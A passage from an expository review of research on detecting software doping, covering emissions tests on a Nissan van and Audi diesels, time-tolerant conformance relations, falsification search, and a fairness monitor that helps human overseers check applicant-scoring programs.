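The main theorem is that, if the contract is satisfiable and the recorded standard behaviour really is behaviour of the product, a robustly clean product passes every test the algorithm can generate, whatever the length b. A product that fails a test is therefore not robustly clean, though a product can pass every test without being robustly clean.

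No test can check l-robust cleanness, the half of the definition that rules out losing behaviour near the standard inputs. Checking it would require seeing all the product's possible runs at once, and a tester sees only one at a time. The reference model therefore covers only u-robust cleanness, the half that rules out adding new behaviour. Suppose a car sometimes emits 1 unit on the official test and sometimes 10, but always emits 10 on the road. With an output tolerance of 1, the car is doped, because it never emits close to 1 on the road. But it passes every test, because 10 also occurs on the official test. Hermanns had complained that test drives cover only the situations that happen to occur, but even an unlimited number of drives would not reveal the doping in this car.

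The gap matters less for ordinary defeat devices, which add high emissions that never occur on the official test. It disappears for products with only one possible output per input, because the two halves then coincide.

Biewer and colleagues nevertheless write that, for large enough b, their algorithm can conduct a "convicting" test for any product that is not robustly clean. This contradicts their own explanation of the untestable half, unless "any" refers only to products that add behaviour. A convicting test exists for those products, but the tester still has to find the right inputs, and a product that varies from run to run has to misbehave during the test. Biewer and colleagues acknowledge in their 2023 paper that the method leaves open how to select test inputs in a meaningful way.

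A fail is much stronger evidence, but only if the recording is complete. In the theory, the standard behaviour includes every output the product can give on the standard inputs. Suppose a car can emit either 100 or 140 milligrams on the official test, the tester has recorded only the 100, and the output tolerance is 50. A similar drive that emits 160 milligrams would then fail, although it is within 50 of the unrecorded 140. Real cars vary in this way because their exhaust systems go through cleaning phases that an outside observer cannot predict. Repeating the official test several times before testing anything else would reduce the risk of a false accusation.

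### Runs that are shifted in time

Human drivers cause a further problem when they follow the speed profile slightly too early or too late. The NEDC includes accelerations of 0.94 metres per second squared, and a driver who starts such an acceleration two seconds late is almost 7 km/h too slow until it ends. On a profile with harder acceleration, the gap is larger and can exceed the input tolerance. The rest of the drive then no longer counts, so a doped car can pass. A clean system can also look doped if its emissions are only slightly late but are compared moment by moment.

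*Conformance Relations and Hyperproperties for Doping Detection in Time and Space* addresses both errors by adding a time tolerance τ to the tolerance for values. It adapts two existing ways of comparing runs:

- Under hybrid conformance, every moment in one run needs a moment in the other, at most τ away, at which the values are close enough.
- Under Skorokhod conformance, one run has to match the other after someone stretches or compresses its time axis by at most τ at any point, without changing the order of events.

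If one run has a peak in emissions followed by a dip, and the other has the dip first, hybrid conformance may accept the pair but Skorokhod conformance can reject it. Hermanns and his coauthors consider such a reversal suspicious, so they want both relations available.

A time tolerance on inputs makes the contract stricter, because more drives then count as close to the official test, while a time tolerance on outputs makes it more lenient. If both tolerances are zero, the result is ordinary robust cleanness.

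If a driver is two seconds late, the emissions should also arrive two seconds late. With a two-second output tolerance, the comparison would accept emissions that arrive exactly when they should, but it would reject them if they came a moment later and accept them if they came much too early. The authors therefore let the tester shift the outputs to match the shift in the inputs before comparing them. The tester has to specify which shifts belong together, and the paper warns that a poor choice can make a doped system count as clean. This adds to the contract another parameter that a manufacturer would want to influence.

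The paper also introduces a logic, HyperSTL*, that can compare a value at one moment in one run with a value at a different moment in another. A tool can use it to check a finite set of recorded runs. For hybrid conformance, the paper shows how to write the whole definition of cleanness in this logic, though only for systems with one output per input. The paper says it is unclear how to extend existing methods to tests of cleanness based on Skorokhod conformance.

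In the group's later tests on a Nissan, half of the drives could be counted only with a time tolerance. The drivers completed six runs on variations of the NEDC, and in three of them the speed differed from the reference by more than the permitted 15 km/h at some point. A tolerance of two seconds brought two of the three within the limit, and three seconds brought in the third. The group considers these tolerances reasonable, but chose them from a table of results after the drives. The verdicts would be harder to dispute if the contract fixed the time tolerance in advance.

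## Tests on a real car and the extension to systems that score people

Hermanns's group tried out robust cleanness on a Nissan NV200 Evalia, a small passenger van with a 1.5-litre Renault diesel engine. The van is in the Euro 6 class, which limits NOx to 80 milligrams per kilometre, and was approved on the NEDC. It reduces NOx by exhaust gas recirculation, in which a software-controlled valve feeds part of the exhaust back into the engine to dilute the oxygen and cool the combustion. Recirculation can reduce performance, and Biewer and colleagues reasoned that a manufacturer might be tempted to use less of it whenever the car is not on a known test.

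### Three drives on the dynamometer

The contract set an input tolerance κi of 15 km/h and an output tolerance κo of 180 milligrams of NOx per kilometre. Hermanns and colleagues call the output tolerance generous, as it is more than twice the legal limit. The researchers fixed the van on a chassis dynamometer and connected a portable measuring system to the exhaust. A human driver then drove three cycles:

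- the NEDC itself, as the standard run
- the NEDC with sharper acceleration, 1.5 instead of 0.94 metres per second squared, at four points in the urban part
- the NEDC with a small sine wave added, so that the planned speed at second t was NEDC(t) + 5 × sin(0.5t) km/h, but never below zero

| | NEDC | Sharper acceleration | Sine wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (m) | 11,029 | 11,081 | 11,171 |
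| Average speed (km/h) | 33 | 29 | 34 |
| CO2 (g/km) | 189 | 186 | 182 |
| NOx (mg/km) | 180 | 204 | 584 |

Both variations, as driven, stayed within 15 km/h of the NEDC run, so the contract applied to both. The run with sharper acceleration emitted 24 milligrams more than the standard run and passed. The sine wave run emitted 404 milligrams more, over three times the standard amount, and violated the contract. One published figure for the passing run looks wrong, because at an average of 29 km/h the run would have taken nearly 23 minutes, about three more than the cycle lasts. The figures for the sine wave run have no such discrepancy.

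### From the violation to a defeat device

Hermanns and colleagues called the sine wave result "effectively an indication of doped software". This is true in the technical sense, since the van violated the contract, but it is harder to tell whether the van has a defeat device.

The main alternative explanation is acceleration. The contract compares only speeds, so two runs can count as close even if the engine works very differently in them. The sine wave adds accelerations of up to 2.5 km/h per second (about 0.7 m/s²). The NEDC itself reaches 0.94 m/s², but it has long stretches at constant speed, whereas the sine wave makes the driver speed up and slow down every 12 or 13 seconds for almost 20 minutes. If the software closes the recirculation valve whenever the driver accelerates, NOx will rise on such a drive even if the software cannot recognise a test. The run with sharper acceleration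 can't rule this out, because it changed only four short stretches.

The extra NOx did not come from a generally more demanding drive. An engine that works harder burns more fuel and emits more CO2, but the van emitted about 4 per cent less CO2 per kilometre than on the NEDC. Short bursts of acceleration with the valve closed could still have produced the extra NOx, since NOx depends on the heat and oxygen in the combustion as well as the amount of fuel. A warmer engine might explain the lower CO2. The contract ignores every sensor reading except speed, including engine temperature.

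The standard run is also a problem, because the van emitted 180 milligrams of NOx on the NEDC, where the law allows 80. Biewer and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not match the van's data sheet. They suspect that the cause was a lack of calibration and of the optimisations a manufacturer would make. The driver also strayed up to 9 km/h from the NEDC profile, where the official rules allow 2. If the equipment overstated all NOx values in the same proportion and the true NEDC figure was 80, the sine wave run would come to about 260. The difference would be just inside the tolerance of 180, so the van would pass despite emitting more than three times as much NOx on the sine wave run.

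A modest change in the speed pattern more than tripled this van's measured NOx, so its result on the official cycle was a poor guide to its emissions in less steady driving. That is a good reason to investigate further. With one van and one run of each kind, the experiment does not show how much the emissions vary by chance or why they rose. Repeated runs at the same engine temperature, with a record of the valve's position, would help answer both questions.

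Hermanns and colleagues had stronger grounds for suspicion with an Audi A7, a model already known to inject less urea solution into the exhaust when the urea tank is nearly empty. On the road, their car emitted 68 milligrams per kilometre with a full tank and 187 with an almost empty one, as expected from the reduced injection. The group identified no such mechanism in the Nissan.

### Searching for revealing test drives

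The researchers had designed the sine wave by hand, and a different wave might have revealed nothing. In *On the Detection of Doped Software by Falsification*, Biewer and Hermanns (2022) proposed choosing the wave by falsification, an automated search for an input that makes a system violate a stated property. Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) described the method in detail in *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight*.

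The search needs a number that tells it how close a drive comes to violating the contract. With a single standard run, this robustness score is

score = κo − |NOx on the standard run − NOx on the new drive|

A negative score means a violation. The Nissan would score 156 for sharper acceleration and −224 for the sine wave. The search then tries to lower the score:

1. It starts with some speed profile and its score.
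2. It changes the profile at random and calculates the new score.
3. If the new score is lower, it continues from the new profile. If the score is higher, it does so only with probability exp(−β × increase), where β is an adjustable setting.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the score is no longer positive or it runs out of attempts.

With β at 0.1, for example, the search has about a 37 per cent chance of accepting a profile that scores 10 points higher. Without these steps in the wrong direction, it could get stuck at a profile that no small change improves, even though a very different profile would reveal a violation.

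The search covers only profiles that stay within κi of the standard run throughout, since the contract allows any emissions beyond that distance. Biewer and colleagues admit that this can miss a violation in rare cases. In their example, the contract covers fuel consumption, and a car wastes so much fuel that it stops before the end of the cycle. Its speed then drops out of the permitted range, so the search excludes the drive.

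The researchers allowed 3,000 attempts per search, which on a real car would take 41 days of nonstop driving in 20-minute cycles. Manufacturers have simulation models but do not publish them, and an outsider looking for fraud could hardly trust them. The group therefore built its own model from recorded drives.

The recordings came from LolaDrives, a phone app. *RTLola on Board* (Biewer, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2021) introduced it so that car owners could carry out road emissions tests themselves. The app reads a car's own sensors through an adapter that costs about €10, whereas the measuring system for an official road test costs about €250,000. The sensors are uncalibrated, so the results are legally only indications.

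The group used the app on two Audi A6 diesels, one registered in 2020 and its successor, registered in 2021. The recordings contain the speed, acceleration and NOx emitted for each second of a drive. The model predicts the NOx at a given speed and acceleration by averaging all recorded NOx values within 2 km/h and 2 m/s² of those values. Adding up the predictions for each second gives an estimate for any cycle. The researchers again set κi to 15 km/h, and they set κo to the difference between the legal limits on the road and in the laboratory.

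| | 2020 Audi | 2021 Audi |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted NOx on the NEDC (mg/km) | 86 | 9 |
| κo (mg/km) | 88 | 40 |
| Predicted NOx on the most revealing cycle (mg/km) | 182 | 11 |
| Lowest score | −8 | 38 |

The search found a predicted violation for the older car but none for the newer one after 100 separate searches. *On the road with RTLola* (Biewer, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2023) reports that the older car had also emitted too much on a valid road test, at 215 milligrams per kilometre against a limit of 168. The violation found by the search is only a prediction, because Biewer and colleagues left driving that cycle for future work. The prediction also depends on the contract, since the older Audi would have passed easily with the Nissan's tolerance of 180.

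The model is crude. Its acceleration window covers most normal driving, from firm braking to brisk acceleration, so its predictions depend mainly on speed. Such a model could hardly have predicted the Nissan's reaction to the sine wave. It also treats every second separately, so it cannot account for the distance travelled since the car started, which Volkswagen's software used. All the recordings come from the road. A car that recognises a dynamometer would have been in its dirty mode on every recorded drive, and the model would then predict dirty-mode emissions for the NEDC too. To detect this, the researchers would have to measure the standard run on a dynamometer.

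The figures for the 2021 car are low partly because the group left out one of its four drives, on which the car emitted 101 milligrams per kilometre, compared with 23 to 30 on the others. The car was cleaning its particulate filter and NOx trap during that drive, though the researchers were not certain that this caused the higher emissions.

Biewer and colleagues present the model as the first step in a cycle. A tester drives the profile that the search finds and, if the prediction was wrong, adds the new data to the model and searches again. This would correct some of the model's errors, and each round requires only one drive.

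### Similar scores for similar applicants

A program that scores people suits this kind of search better than a car does, because a computer can run it on thousands of invented applicants and needs no learned model. Biewer and colleagues adapt f-cleanness for this purpose. If P is the scoring program, they require that for every actual applicant i and every possible applicant i′,

dOut(P(i), P(i′)) ≤ f(dIn(i, i′))

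Similar applicants must get similar scores. There is no standard applicant equivalent to a car's official test, so each actual applicant serves as the reference in turn.

The definition extends an earlier one by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, in which the permitted difference in scores is a fixed number L times the difference between the applicants. Biewer and colleagues use an invented hiring program to show why this is too rigid. The program adds up points for five marks, each between 0 and 1. They measure the difference between two applicants as the square root of the average squared difference between their marks.

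Two applicants have the same marks except for skills, where one has 0.20 and the other 0.19. A small jump in the points for skills gives them total scores of 0.53 and 0.50, which the researchers consider fair. The applicants are 0.0045 apart, so L must be at least 6.7 to allow this difference in scores. In a second version of the program, applicants with skill marks of 0.20 and 0.13 score 0.67 and 0.49, which the researchers consider unfair. But these two applicants are 0.0313 apart, so with L at 6.7 their scores may differ by up to 0.21, and the program passes.

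A function f can be stricter at larger distances. The example function permits a difference of about 0.04 for the first pair and 0.13 for the second, so only the second pair violates it. Oddly, it lets the scores of applicants exactly 0.01 apart differ by 0.081, but those of applicants slightly further apart by only about 0.041. Biewer and colleagues offer the function only as an illustration, but it shows how easily a fairness rule can produce results that its designers probably did not intend.

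### A monitor for the human overseer

The fairness monitor runs alongside the scoring program. For each real applicant, it searches for an invented one with similar data whose score differs by more than f permits. It uses the same random search as for the cars and stops after a set time. It then reports the worst case it found, with a fairness score between 0 and 1 if the difference is within the limit and below 0 if it is not. The second pair in the hiring example would get about −0.43, because their scores differ by 1.43 times the permitted amount.

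Comparing real applicants only with each other would be simpler, but unfair treatment of an applicant could then be detected only if a suitable counterpart had also applied. Invented applicants avoid this problem, but some are implausible, and a person has to recognise and dismiss those cases.

Biewer and colleagues illustrate the monitor with an imaginary university that scores applicants for a doctoral programme in computer science. The program considers the ranking of their last university, their grades and a test result. An employee called Unica rejects everyone below a certain score unless she finds a problem with the scoring. Out of 4,096 applicants, the monitor flags three:

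- Alexa has a low score and would be rejected. Her invented counterpart, who differs only in coming from the university ranked one place below hers, would not be. Unica finds out that most students at Alexa's university are people of colour, unlike those at the other, and suspects racial discrimination.
- John has an average score and his counterpart a much lower one. Unica looks at his poor grades and his test result of 13 per cent, decides that the program has overrated him, and rejects him.
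- Eugene has a top score and his counterpart an average one. Unica thinks his score is too high, but he would have stayed in the running anyway, so nothing changes.

The monitor reports only that two scores are too far apart, not which of them is wrong. Unica reaches opposite conclusions about Alexa and John by looking at their files. The clue to racial discrimination also came from her research, since the program received no information about race. The example shows how the monitor could help a careful overseer, but not how often real overseers would draw the right conclusions, because the applicants, the scores and Unica's decisions are all invented.

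The monitor also detects only one kind of unfairness. A program that consistently gives low scores to graduates of low-ranked universities can satisfy the definition even if the ranking itself is biased, just as a car that is equally dirty in all conditions counts as robustly clean. Biewer and colleagues suggest recording the results and checking whether the monitor flags some groups more often than others, which might reveal some of this bias.

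They acknowledge other difficulties. Choosing the distances and f is an unsolved problem, both moral and technical, since somebody has to decide how many places in a ranking are worth one grade. The search may also run out of time before it finds an unfair case, and an overseer who sees no warning may wrongly conclude that the program has treated the applicant fairly. The psychological benefits they hope for, greater alertness and better-founded trust, still need testing with real users. Applicants who saw their own results could copy details from a higher-scoring counterpart to improve their chances.

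The philosophical argument for the monitor is that people can be responsible for a decision only if they have good enough reason to believe they know its consequences. Someone who merely approves an opaque program's scores lacks such reason. The monitor would give Unica some knowledge of the consequences. She would also be responsible for more, because the university could then expect her to notice and correct at least some unfair scores.

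The legal argument has a similar limit. Treating similar people differently is discrimination only if there is no good reason for it. No formula can settle what counts as a good reason, so Biewer and colleagues rely on human judgement. They also argue that using such a monitor would be a legal duty if it were the only way to ensure effective oversight, but they do not show that it is.

They based this argument on a draft of the European Union's AI Act, which requires people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee high-risk AI systems. The Act has since become law, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to university admissions and recruitment, and the later one to AI built into products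 that already fall under EU safety rules.
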